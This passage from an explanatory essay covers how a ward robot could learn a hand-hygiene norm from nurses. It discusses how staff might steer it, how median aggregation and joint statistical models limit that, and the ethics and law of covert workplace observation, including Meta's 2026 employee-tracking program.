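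Collecting four times as many comparisons from each person roughly halves the guaranteed limit on what anyone can gain by lying. The method also guarantees a limit on the AI's possible loss in performance, which has two parts. One part shrinks as more people take part, but the other grows. If the hospital doubled the number of nurses, it would need about four times as many comparisons from each nurse to keep the second part constant. These guarantees are mathematical, and the researchers didn't test whether people become more honest under the method.

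*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that removes the reward for exaggeration more directly. It counts only which side each person takes on each question, so claiming to feel strongly has no effect. The method is strategyproof when each person's values are a weighted sum of known features. One version answers each question as a randomly chosen person would.

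The drawback is again that strong feelings don't count. If a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite, the majority usually gets its way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much total benefit the random version can lose in such cases. But when they applied it to real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, it lost only a limited share of the possible benefit. The worst case requires an unusual pattern of opinion that didn't occur in those four datasets.

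A less strict approach ties a group's influence to its size. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method that limits a group's incentive to manipulate according to its true share of the population. This would suit a hospital that worries more about one profession dominating the others than about a single nurse determined to steer the norm.

### When steering requires action

Most of these results concern reports, which take no effort to falsify, whereas a nurse who tries to steer the norm by cleaning her hands has to actually clean them. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this effort can keep people honest, and their reasoning is easiest to follow in a small vote.

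Making people vote by carrying out an option, rather than just announcing a choice, can reduce their incentive to mislead. Suppose three people choose among three options, and ties are broken at random. One of them values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for her second and third choices. If she votes honestly, all three options tie, which is worth 0.33 to her on average. If she switches to her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. But if she has to carry out the option she votes for, she gets its value in addition to the winner's. She then gets 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 by voting honestly and 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 by switching, so she stays honest. If her values could be any three numbers that add up to one, she would have a reason to mislead in a third of the possibilities when she only announces her vote, but in only a ninth when she has to act on it.

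Longer demonstrations make misleading the AI less worthwhile, as Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) show in an earlier version of the paper. Suppose a demonstrator values three options at 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07. Pretending to prefer the second option gains her about 0.12 in the final vote and loses her only 0.03 each time she chooses it, so she would pretend if once were enough. But if the AI watches seven rounds and goes by her most frequent choice, she has to pretend at least four times, and her total loss slightly exceeds the gain.

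The ward can apply this by having the robot learn from weeks of real work instead of a short session in a training room. But making an act harder to keep up doesn't always deter people. Roy's machinists gave up piece-rate earnings every day to protect their rates, because a bad rate could last for years. If a robot will keep its norm for years, a few weeks of acting could seem worthwhile too.

The median protects against exaggerated actions as well as exaggerated reports. Exaggerating through actions takes extra effort, which a nurse has even less reason to make if it can't move the norm in her favor. But effort can also keep her from showing the robot what she wants. She may want it to clean for 50 seconds but clean for only 10 herself because she is busy. Her example rarely changes the median, so she has little reason to take longer just to teach the robot. The robot then learns what she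 does rather than what she wants. That suits this ward, whose target is the practised norm, but not a hospital that wants a stricter robot.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' guarantee carries over less well because their method gives people a fixed set of comparisons to answer, whereas a nurse can choose which rooms to walk through and how often. The hospital can partly correct for this by sampling the same number of passes from each nurse at random times.

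People may also exaggerate when it can't help them. The procedure that matches applicants to graduate psychology programs in Israel gives them no reason to misstate their preferences. Yet Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer found that some applicants ranked an unfunded place above a funded one in the same program. The hospital should therefore explain to staff why exaggerating won't work, using the five cleaning times as an example.

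### Choosing whom to learn from

Computer scientists have studied a related problem in which people change their behavior to get a favorable decision about themselves. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school selecting students. The number of books in a home predicts success at school, but if the school counted books, parents could fill an attic with unread ones. In the paper's model, the school publishes its rule first, and families then decide whether meeting it is worth the cost.

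If the school knows what pretending costs, it can allow for it. Suppose it wants children from homes that had at least 50 books, and families are willing to buy up to 100 more to get a place. The school can require 150, which only homes that started with at least 50 can reach. But suitable families then have to buy up to 100 books they don't need. The requirement also fails if some families can afford more books than others. Treiman and colleagues point out that models of this kind assume people respond rationally.

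Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to compute nearly optimal rules when the cost has a simple form, as it does with books. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. They also proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, even finding a rule that no small change would improve is intractable in general.

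On the ward, this matters if the robot learns only from exemplary nurses. Suppose the hospital wants nurses who would clean their hands before at least 70% of touches even if they had nothing to gain, but nurses who want a say in the robot's norm would raise their rate by up to 15 points to be chosen. A cutoff of 85% selects the right nurses. But it also changes their behavior, so the hospital shouldn't train the robot on anything they did while trying to qualify.

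### Telling steering from honest disagreement

Nurses who clean their hands for 10 seconds and nurses who clean for 50 may simply disagree. The difference lies in what their behavior responds to. Honest behavior depends on what a nurse thinks is right, while steering also depends on how the robot learns and what everyone else is doing. The hospital can vary those things and see what changes:

| What the hospital does | If staff are steering | If staff honestly disagree |
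|---|---|---|
| Compares cleaning times with sensor records from before anyone knew about the robot | People far from the middle have moved further out | The spread is about the same |
| Tells staff the robot's current estimate | People push harder when it is far from what they want | Their times don't depend on it |
| Replaces the mean with the median and explains why | Exaggeration fades | Little changes |
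| Asks staff anonymously what they want, in a survey that won't train the robot | Answers are milder than behavior | Answers match behavior |

In the example with 200 demonstrators, honest times would run from 10 to 50 seconds and steered times from 0 to 60, so the spread would grow by half. The observer effect would more likely raise most people's times together. Teaching is harder to rule out, because a teacher exaggerates too. The robot's estimate can help distinguish the two, since someone teaching the ward's usual practice should stop exaggerating once the robot has learned it, while someone who is steering continues until the estimate reaches the time she wants.

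Sudden changes by several nurses at once may mean that they are coordinating to steer the norm, or that they attended the same hygiene course. The hospital should check the training calendar before it suspects coordination.

Inconsistent answers are a poor sign that someone is steering the norm. In an experiment in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), removing the people who answered most inconsistently reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A nurse who always exaggerates in the same direction would look very consistent, so such a filter could remove undecided staff and leave her with more influence.

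Removing extreme values is also risky, because some may reflect sincere habits. A nurse who cleans her hands for 50 seconds near the robot may have done so for years because she looks after transplant patients. Sensor records from before the robot arrived would show the habit, and the hospital can ask her about it. If the hospital uses the median, it can keep her data without deciding whether she is sincere.

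## Combine watched, unwatched and taught behavior in one estimate

The hospital may have three kinds of records: many made by observers in full view of the staff, a few made by sensors when no observer was there, and some lessons nurses gave the robot. Using only the sensor records would waste most of the data. Pooling everything as if it came from one source would lead the robot to infer Norm 2. A joint model uses all the records but describes each observation regime separately.

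### What one regime can't show

Suppose the hospital has only the observers' records, in which staff clean their hands in passing 35% of the time. Staff might do so just as often when unwatched and not care about observers. Or they might do so only 3% of the time when unwatched and care a great deal about observers. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and would still fit if the hospital collected a million more of these records.

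Ali and Bénabou (2020), in *Image versus Information*, reach a similar conclusion with an economic model. Making individual behavior visible gets people to do more for the public good, but makes their behavior less informative about what society values. Chatbot developers have a related problem. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that users copy an answer only if they like it and bother to copy it, so a user who doesn't copy an answer may still have liked it.

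Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a learner can choose several environments to watch a person in, it needs only a small number of experiments to recover the person's reward as fully as theory allows. But *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that with some exogenous variables (those outside the expert's control), no number of experts is enough.

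Changing how nurses are observed is a similar experiment, except that being watched also gives a nurse something new to care about. The hospital therefore has to assume something about how the effect of being watched in one situation relates to its effect in another.

### The simplest joint model

The simplest model keeps the earlier assumption that an observer multiplies the odds of cleaning by the same factor in every situation, which adds the same amount to the log-odds:

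$$\log\frac{p_{s,o}}{1-p_{s,o}} = \theta_s + w_o$$

Here p is the share of occasions on which staff clean their hands in situation s under regime o. The situation term θ is the log-odds of cleaning when nobody is watching, and w is the amount the regime shifts those log-odds, which is zero for unwatched staff. The norm sets θ for situation B, which is −2.20 under Norm 1 (a 10% cleaning rate) and 0.41 under Norm 2 (60%).

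With two situations and one kind of observer, the model has three unknowns. What the hospital can learn depends on how many rates it has measured:

| Records | Rates measured | What they establish |
|---|---|---|
| Watched A and B | 2 | Nothing about the shift, since any value fits |
| Watched A and B, unwatched A | 3 | The shift and the unwatched rate at B, if the assumption holds |
| Watched and unwatched A and B | 4 | Whether the assumption holds |

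Suppose the ward has 1,000 watched cases of each situation and 100 unwatched cases of A. It has no unwatched cases of B, which is the rate that would distinguish the norms. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Convert the rates to log-odds. Watched A is log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, unwatched A is log(0.60/0.40) = 0.41, and watched B is log(0.35/0.65) = −0.62.
2. Subtract unwatched A from watched A to get the shift, 1.79, which is the logarithm of the earlier factor of six.
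3. Subtract the shift from watched B: −0.62 − 1.79 = −2.41.
4. Convert back to a percentage. Log-odds of −2.41 correspond to 8%.

The uncertainty comes from all three measured rates. For a rate calculated from x cleanings and y omissions, the variance of the log-odds is about 1/x + 1/y, so the total is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{900}+\tfrac{1}{100}\right)+\left(\tfrac{1}{60}+\tfrac{1}{40}\right)+\left(\tfrac{1}{350}+\tfrac{1}{650}\right)\approx 0.057$$

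The square root is 0.239, and 1.96 times that is 0.47, so the 95% interval runs from −2.88 to −1.94, or from about 5% to 13%. The estimate is slightly below the true rate of 10% because observers on this ward actually shift B by 1.58, not 1.79. But it is far from the 60% that Norm 2 predicts.

The 100 unwatched cases account for 73% of the variance. Even unlimited watched data would narrow the interval to 6–12%, while 300 more unwatched cases of A would narrow it to 6–11%. The interval is valid only if each case comes from a different person. If each nurse supplied ten cases of each kind, correcting for repeated observations would widen it to 4–15%.

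### When observers affect one situation more than another

Economists use the same subtraction, called difference-in-differences, to estimate the effects of policies, and they call the assumption of a constant shift "parallel trends". *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) warns that if this assumption holds for a quantity, it generally fails for the quantity's logarithm. The choice of scale also matters on the ward. Observation raises the rate at A by 30 percentage points, or by a factor of 1.5. Subtracting 30 points from B's watched rate of 35% predicts an unwatched rate of 5%, while dividing by 1.5 predicts 23%. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) provides tests that can flag cases where the choice of scale needs particular care.

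Log-odds fit some of the Taiwanese hospital data well. The gap that Wu and colleagues found ranged from 16 to 28 percentage points across groups of departments, but the shifts in log-odds were all between 1.0 and 1.2.

The shift differed greatly between occupations, however, at 1.5 for nurses and 0.45 for physicians. Subtracting the nurses' shift from the physicians' watched rate would have predicted that unwatched physicians clean their hands 32% of the time, but the undercover students saw them do so 57% of the time. A hospital should therefore estimate a separate shift for each occupation, especially if nurses supply most of its cases of A and physicians on their rounds supply most of its cases of B.

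The same error can arise between situations, as in a hypothetical ward where the observer is known to disapprove of anyone who walks past a sink. Unwatched staff still clean their hands in passing 10% of the time, but observation shifts B by 3.58, twice as much as A, so watched staff do so 80% of the time. Subtracting 1.79 gives an estimate of 40%, with an interval from 29% to 52%. The true rate of 10% is far outside that interval, and the estimate is closer to Norm 2 than to Norm 1, but the hospital could not detect the error from the three rates it measured.

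Twenty unwatched cases of B would probably expose a large error in the rate. At the true rate, the hospital would expect about two cleanings. If the rate were 40%, it would see two or fewer only 0.4% of the time, and even at 29% it would do so only 4% of the time. Twenty cases can't measure the rate precisely, though, since two cleanings out of 20 are compatible with anything from 1% to 32%.

If the hospital can't get any unwatched cases of B, it can still check how wrong the assumption would have to be to change its conclusion. On the original ward, the unwatched rate of B would be 18% if observers shifted B half as much as A, and 1.5% if they shifted it twice as much as A. The exact rate is uncertain, but Norm 1 fits better throughout that range.

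### Two ways to pool biased and unbiased data

The closest published test of a constant shift comes from public health. *Data Fusion for High-Resolution Estimation* (Guan, Sahoo and colleagues, 2025) makes estimates for each American state from a large online survey whose respondents weren't typical of the population. The method finds the shift in log-odds that makes the survey match a reliable average for the eastern states, then applies that shift to every state.

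They could check the results because reliable figures existed for every state. The average error fell from 15 percentage points to 3 for COVID-19 vaccination, and from 13 to 3 for enrollment in Medicaid, the public health insurance program. For food assistance, the survey was already accurate to about one point, and the correction did not make it worse. A more cautious method that corrected only the eastern states left errors of 9 points for vaccination and 8 for Medicaid. On the ward, the equivalent method would correct A and leave B at 35%.

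This is encouraging evidence for the ward's calculation, but the survey asked the same question in every state. On the ward, observers may care differently about touching a patient than about walking past one. The survey's bias also came from who answered rather than from people changing their behavior.

The alternative is to assume nothing about the bias and rely on a small unbiased sample. Jung and Yang (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, combine a small randomized trial with a large set of ordinary records that may be badly biased. Part of their method comes from prediction-powered inference, which uses biased data only to make predictions and then corrects them with reliable data. In its simplest form, the estimate is

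$$\hat{p} = \underbrace{\text{average prediction for all cases}}_{\text{large sample}} + \underbrace{\text{average of (actual − predicted)}}_{\text{small unbiased sample}}$$

Suppose the hospital uses its watched data to predict how likely staff are to clean their hands as they pass at each time of day. The predictions average 35% across all the passes that the door sensors count. They average 36% across a random sample of 100 unwatched passes, but staff clean their hands on only 10 of those. The estimate is 35 + (10 − 36) = 9%. Doubling the predictions would not bias the estimate, because the correction would grow with them.

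Jung and Yang add weights that determine how much to borrow from the biased records. With the best weights, the estimate's variance is never higher than it would be using the trial alone. If the two samples cover different kinds of people, the method also has to reweight one to match the other, and mistakes in that reweighting can bring the bias back.

But the hospital then needs unwatched cases of B. With 100 of them and no predictions, its interval would run from 5% to 18%. Assuming a constant shift gave a narrower interval, 5% to 13%, without any such cases, but that interval is reliable only if the shift really is constant. A sensible compromise is to use the assumption when planning and collect enough unwatched cases of B to check it.

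Most recent work on AI training treats human data as the reliable part. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), for example, combines people's judgments with an AI's and defines bias as the AI's departure from the people's. In the hospital's case, the people's behavior is itself biased, so the hospital can't use such a method until it decides which human records to trust.

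### Lessons need their own model

A nurse teaching Norm 1 cleans her hands almost every time before touching a patient and almost never in passing. Teaching raises the first rate and lowers the second, so a single regime shift for lessons can't describe it.

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) offer a general way to combine different kinds of behavior. They treat each as an approximately optimal choice for the reward the person has in mind. To use an action as evidence, a programmer has to specify which options the person had and what each would mean for the robot's behavior. The Boltzmann formula then gives the probability of the choice.

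For example, suppose the ward robot stops at a sink while passing through a room, and a nurse switches it off. If she had left it on, it would have finished cleaning its hands. Her choice is evidence that she would rather the robot do nothing than clean its hands there.

If the records are independent once the norm is known, the robot can multiply their probabilities:

$$P(\text{all records}\mid N)=\prod_i P_i(c_i \mid N, C_i)$$

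Here c is what the person did, C is the set of options, and each kind of behavior has its own model P. On the ward, the models could be:

| Behavior | Options | What makes an option attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Unwatched work | Clean hands or skip | Following the norm and saving effort |
| Watched work | Clean hands or skip | The same, plus the observer's approval |
| Lesson | The demonstrations she could give | What the robot would learn |
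| Switching the robot off | Switch it off or leave it on | What the robot would do next |

Jeon and colleagues' list of behaviors has no term for an observer's approval, so the hospital has to add one. They warn that the programmer may get people's options wrong when nobody has listed them. A robot with a bad enough model of people could infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

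Lessons are most useful when two candidate norms predict the same ordinary behavior. For example, unwatched staff who help a patient and then fetch a glass of water skip the second cleaning 80% of the time. They may think it is unnecessary, or they may think they should do it but usually not bother. If both explanations predict 80%, observing more unwatched cases can't show which is right.

The earlier formula for showing doesn't help either. It assumes the teacher is addressing a literal learner, which would expect equally many omissions under both explanations and so learn nothing from any lesson. The hospital needs a model in which teachers leave out their lapses. Suppose that when the second cleaning is unnecessary, 60% of teachers skip it and the rest include it, and that when it is required, only 5% skip it. If the nurse hands over the glass without cleaning her hands, that one lesson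 raises the probability that the cleaning is unnecessary from 50% to 92%. If she does clean them, the probability falls only from 50% to 30%, because careful teachers often do more than the rule requires. The hospital can estimate such percentages by asking nurses to teach rules it already knows.

Each kind of evidence also fills gaps left by the others. In a simple grid world, *MAVRL* (2026) learned a reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and commands to stop. Demonstrations left little uncertainty along the experts' routes but a lot elsewhere. Commands to stop showed which places to avoid but little about where to go. Together they recovered the reward accurately.

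Jeon and colleagues found in their tests that demonstrations were most informative at first and comparisons became more useful later. The hospital could start with lessons and, once only two norms remain plausible, show nurses two videos of the robot passing a sink and ask which they prefer. If nurses can choose how to respond to the robot, their choice is also evidence. A nurse who switches the robot off when she could have corrected it probably thinks stopping it was better.

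### Bounding the wish to please

Nurses may also try to do what they think the researchers want. Economists call the resulting change in behavior an experimenter demand effect. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measure how large this effect could be by causing it deliberately. They tell some participants that they expect people who read these instructions to do more of something than usual, and tell others that they expect less. If these messages are stronger than any hint already in the experiment, average behavior without the effect lies between the two groups' averages.

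The method works only if people, on average, go along with the request. When de Quidt and colleagues had the same people make a choice before and after a strong request, about 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't change, and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

Across seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants and 11 standard tasks, the gap between the two groups averaged 0.13 standard deviations. The gap averaged 0.6 when the researchers instead told people "You will do us a favor" by doing more or less. In one task, participants pressed keys for ten minutes, with or without pay for performance. Using the weaker messages, the researchers estimated that the effect of pay was between 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations. Using the stronger ones, they estimated that it was between 0.23 and 1.21. Both ranges are above zero, so a wish to please couldn't explain the whole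 effect.

Later work is also reassuring. In *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) tested whether a dishonest researcher could use such messages to produce false results. Strong messages that pushed the two sides of a comparison in opposite directions didn't eliminate or reverse any of four well-known effects. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* that good design is normally enough and that bounds work well when doubts remain.

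But the method wouldn't find the unwatched rate on the ward. For a behavior that 35% of people perform, 0.13 standard deviations is about 6 percentage points, while observers raise the rate in passing by 25 points. Such narrow bounds around the watched rate would miss the true 10% by a wide margin. The stronger messages might give bounds 29 points wide, but these would include 10% only if nearly all of that width were below 35%. An auditor's presence probably influences people much more than either message does, which violates the method's main assumption.

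It is better suited to the anonymous survey about what the robot should do, particularly since participants in de Quidt and colleagues' experiments responded to stated expectations about as strongly whether their choices were hypothetical or for real money. The hospital could tell half the respondents that it expects people who read these instructions to favor a strict robot, and tell the other half the opposite. If most people in both halves say that the robot needn't clean its hands in passing, a wish to please is unlikely to explain the answer. The hospital shouldn't try this with real hand-cleaning before touching a patient, since it would be telling half the nurses that it expects them to clean their hands less.

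### Checks to run before trusting the estimate

The hospital should first test the model on simulated data from two wards, one that follows Norm 1 and one that follows Norm 2, and see how often the model identifies the right norm. The simulation should use as many records as the hospital really has. The hospital should then leave some real unwatched cases of B out of the calculation and compare them with the model's predictions.

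The hospital should also run the model without the lessons. Multiplying probabilities can hide a conflict between the counts and the lessons, because the larger or more confidently modeled set of records dominates the result. If the counts favor Norm 1 and the lessons favor Norm 2, nurses may be cleaning their hands in passing to set a good example. The hospital should find out whether they are before it combines the counts and the lessons.

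A constant shift can't remove steering, because a nurse who wants the robot to learn Norm 2 changes only what she does in situation B. Both norms require clean hands before touching a patient, so she has no reason to change what she does in A. Suppose the nurses who make 40% of the watched passes at B clean their hands every time, and the rest do so 35% of the time. The watched rate at B rises to 61%, and the model predicts an unwatched rate of 21%, with an interval from 14% to 29% that excludes the true 10%. If other nurses steered in the opposite direction, the average might look normal.

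The hospital should therefore look at individual nurses as well as the average. With ten watched passes each and ordinary differences between people, only about one nurse in 500 would clean her hands every time. If many do, the hospital should compare their rates in A and B with their unwatched records. A nurse whose rate rises sharply in B but hardly in A may be steering, or she may believe that the observer cares most about people who walk past sinks. Either way, the hospital shouldn't use her watched passes to estimate the unwatched rate. It can still count one vote per nurse to choose between the norms.

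## Choose between covert observation and announced teaching

The joint model works only if the hospital has some records of staff who think nobody is watching. The hospital has to decide whether to record ordinary shifts without telling staff that the robot learns, or to announce the robot's purpose and ask nurses to teach it. Observation is covert as long as staff think the robot only carries supplies, even though they will see it roll past every bed on the ward.

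### What each kind of record is worth

Covert records measure the practised norm directly. A nurse who doesn't know the robot is learning can't perform for it or steer it. The hospital can give the raw counts to a literal learner without guessing how nurses react to observers.

A covert record isn't necessarily more informative than an announced one. When an unwatched nurse walks past the sink, the odds in favor of Norm 1 rise by a factor of 2.25 (90% against 40%). When a watched nurse does the same, they rise by a factor of 6.5 (65% against 10%), because few people would break a rule in front of an observer. But the robot can use the second figure only if the hospital knows how observation changes behavior, and learning that requires unwatched records.

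To compare lessons with ordinary work, take the average effect of one record on the logarithm of the odds:

$$g=\sum_b P(b)\,\ln\frac{L_1(b)}{L_2(b)}$$

P(b) is how often staff actually do b, and L₁ and L₂ are the probabilities the learner assigns to b under each norm. The robot needs roughly ln 99 / g records, or 4.6 / g, to move from even odds to 99 to 1. The table assumes that Norm 1 is true and that every record comes from a different person.

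| One record | g | Records needed for 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| An unwatched nurse cares for a patient, and passes through another room one time in five | 0.11 | 42 |
| An unwatched nurse passes through a room | 0.55 | 8 |
| A watched nurse passes through a room, and the robot knows the watched rates | 0.89 | 5 |
| A nurse teaches Norm 1 to a literal learner (α = 5) | 0.68 | 7 |

A lesson is therefore worth about six patients' ordinary care, mainly because a teacher deliberately walks past a sink. This advantage shrinks when nurses clean their hands as they pass to set a good example. If they do so in more than 23% of lessons, a lesson is worth less than ordinary care. Above 27%, lessons push the robot toward Norm 2. The hospital can roughly estimate this share by asking nurses to teach another rule that sometimes lets them skip a precaution, such as when they don't need gloves, and counting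 how many put gloves on anyway.

The hospital can also ask a teacher questions, such as why staff usually skip the second hand-cleaning when they fetch a patient a glass of water. A covert observer can't ask without revealing the observation.

Covert records also include many private lapses and self-interested acts. If the robot's list of candidate norms doesn't include the rule that staff are neglecting, the robot may conclude that people on the ward care more about saving a few seconds than avoiding infection.

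Staff may eventually find out, but if they do so gradually, it does little harm to the records themselves. If staff who have noticed make 20% of the supposedly unwatched passes, the rate of hand-cleaning rises from 10% to 15%. The robot would favor Norm 2 only once they made about 84% of the passes.

If staff later learn that a supply robot was secretly recording them, they may suspect every dispenser and door sensor, which would leave the hospital unable to assume that anyone is behaving as if unwatched. Experimental economists mostly refuse to deceive participants for a similar reason, since people who expect a trick respond to the trick instead of the task. Announcing the robot can also have lasting effects. People who rejected unfair offers while training an AI kept rejecting them after the training ended.

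### Whether people should have a say

A new employee at a care home doesn't ask colleagues for permission to learn from them, and it isn't obvious why a robot should have to.

Colleagues forget most of what they see, while a robot's records can be copied, searched and put to other uses. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in the way people expect in a given setting. On her account, a nurse has no complaint if a colleague sees her skip washing her hands, but she may have one if a record of it ends up in a training file. This weakens the argument that behavior in front of others is public and so open to anyone. Much of the behavior also takes place at a patient's bedside, and the patient hasn't agreed to be observed either.

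The risk from a single record of hand-cleaning is trivial, but an employer that holds records of how people work can find new uses for them. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (Bussewitz, 2026) describes a pharmacist whose managers tracked her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. It also covers a university investigation that found common monitoring programs had shared workers' names and other personal data with hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. In the same article, Wilneida Negrón of the nonprofit Coworker says employers often try the most intrusive tools on the workers with the least power. On a hospital ward, those workers might be the cleaners and agency nurses.

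The hospital could also record first and ask for consent afterwards. That gives people a real choice only if it asks before the robot trains on the recordings. Once the robot has trained on a thousand nurses, deleting one nurse's file doesn't remove her influence from what it learned. The hospital would have to retrain the robot without her, and it is unlikely to do that for each person who objects.

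Consent to being recorded also doesn't cover how the robot applies what it learns. A nurse who refuses still has to work beside the robot, which may hold her to a norm it learned from everyone else. Having a say in the norm, through the anonymous survey or a vote on what the robot has learned, protects her. The hospital could give her that say even after covert observation, and it could also get every nurse's signed consent without ever asking what the robot should do. People who teach the robot get some say through their lessons, but patients, who have at least as much at stake, would get none.

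Covert observation also works less well as it becomes more common. One hidden study leaves most people's trust intact, but if hospitals ran such studies routinely, staff would assume they were always being recorded and would stop behaving as they do when unwatched. *Almost all workers want their employers to legally have to disclose AI* (Cawley, 2026) reports near-universal support among workers for a legal duty to disclose AI monitoring.

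### What research ethics codes allow

Research ethics codes can allow covert observation. Under the American Psychological Association's code, psychologists may go without informed consent when they watch people in their ordinary setting without intervening (naturalistic observation). The study must not be likely to cause distress or harm, disclosure of the results must not put anyone's job, finances or reputation at risk, and the researchers must protect confidentiality. The code has a similar exception for studies of how well an organization works, but only if nobody's employability is at risk. A promise not to use the records for discipline is therefore an ethical requirement as well as a way to reduce steering.

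The exceptions to consent are narrower for recordings. Psychologists need consent before they record voices or images, unless they are only observing natural behavior in public places and don't expect the recording to identify or harm anyone. If the study's design involves deception, they may get consent afterwards. The British Psychological Society's test for observation without consent is whether people in that place would expect strangers to observe them. A hospital lobby passes, but a four-bed patient room probably doesn't.

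If the hospital tells staff that the robot doesn't record anything, it has moved from nondisclosure to deception. The American code permits deception only if the study has significant value and no effective alternative is feasible. Researchers must then explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and must let people withdraw their data. The hospital would find it hard to show that it has no feasible alternative, since dispensers and volunteers can supply records of unwatched behavior.

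US federal rules for human research are similar. They define behavior as private if it occurs where a person can reasonably expect nobody to be observing or recording. An ethics board can waive consent for such research if the risk is minimal, the study couldn't practicably go ahead otherwise, and the waiver doesn't harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must inform participants afterwards.

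However, these rules apply only to research, which the US regulations define as a systematic investigation meant to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A hospital that trains a robot for its own wards could argue it is improving a service, and a company could argue it is building a product. Either project might go ahead without review by an ethics board, even though the staff would be in the same position as research participants.

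### What the law requires

European law leaves little room for covert training data. The European Court of Human Rights set out its main tests for workplace monitoring in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). An employer had monitored an engineer's messages on an account meant for customers, including some to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his private life, partly because the national courts hadn't established whether he knew in advance that his employer might read his messages. Courts must also consider how intrusive the monitoring is, the employer's reasons, whether a less intrusive method would work, the consequences for the employee, and the safeguards.

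Two years later, the court accepted covert monitoring in *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain*. A supermarket manager who had noticed losses installed visible cameras at the doors and hidden ones at the tills, and told staff only about the visible ones. Within ten days, the footage showed employees stealing. The court found no violation because the manager had a reasonable suspicion of serious misconduct, the losses were large, and the filming was short and confined to an area open to the public. But it held that only an overriding need to protect significant interests could justify giving no prior notice. Wanting better training data is a much weaker reason for covert observation than suspecting organized theft, and a patient's room is more private than a checkout.

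The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, is stricter about notice. Under Article 13, an organization that collects personal data from people must tell them at that time who it is, why it wants the data and how long it will keep them, among other things. In December 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about ticket inspectors' body cameras in Stockholm, that Article 13 applies to people whom a camera records. The same reasoning would apply to a robot's camera, so a hospital could not use the research exception in Article 14, which covers data from other sources and excuses researchers from giving notice when it would seriously impair their study. The European Commission has proposed a research exception for Article 13 as well, but for cases where notice is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and telling the staff of one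 ward takes little effort.

The GDPR doesn't cover truly anonymous data, so a dispenser that only counts presses is unlikely to cause legal problems. Door and bed sensors that record exact times could identify a nurse if someone compares those times with the shift schedule.

Signed consent may not solve the hospital's legal problem either. European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer, so they rarely accept consent as the legal basis for processing staff data. They do accept it in an example where a film crew wants to film part of an office, and employees who would rather not appear get an equivalent desk elsewhere without penalty. A small group of genuine volunteers on the ward would fit that example much better than a form that every nurse has to sign.

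The EU's AI Act also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. High-risk systems include those that monitor and evaluate employees. A robot that only fetches supplies may fall outside this category, but one that reports workers' lapses would be harder to exclude. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so employers need to check which date applies to their system.

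American employers have far more freedom. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters in April 2026 that federal law sets no limit on worker surveillance and that state laws require at most a general notice. New York, Connecticut and Delaware, for example, require employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring. But federal wiretap law does restrict secret recording of conversations, which matters for a robot with a microphone, and some states require everyone in a private conversation to agree. Illinois requires a written release for biometric data such as face scans, although its supreme court has applied a health care exception to some hospital workers. A private employer with a union must also bargain before it installs hidden cameras.

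### Meta's program

Ajunwa was commenting on a program at Meta. In April 2026, Meta told its US employees that it was installing software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots. The tool, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to help train AI agents on things they did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus. Employees could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to an internal memo that Reuters saw. Meta therefore announced the observation but didn't ask employees to teach. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance.

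When an employee asked how to opt out, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta didn't install the tool in Europe, which Platformer attributes to privacy and labor law.

Meta was about to lay off roughly 10% of its workforce, and some employees thought they were training their own replacements. At a meeting on April 30, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg apparently explained why he wanted their data in particular. Turner's *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* quotes him as saying that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and reports his claim that Meta's staff were on average more intelligent than the contractors it could hire. Common Dreams reports that in the leaked audio he also promised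 that no human was watching and that none of the data was for tracking performance. The Register (2026) noted that Meta hadn't confirmed the recording was authentic.

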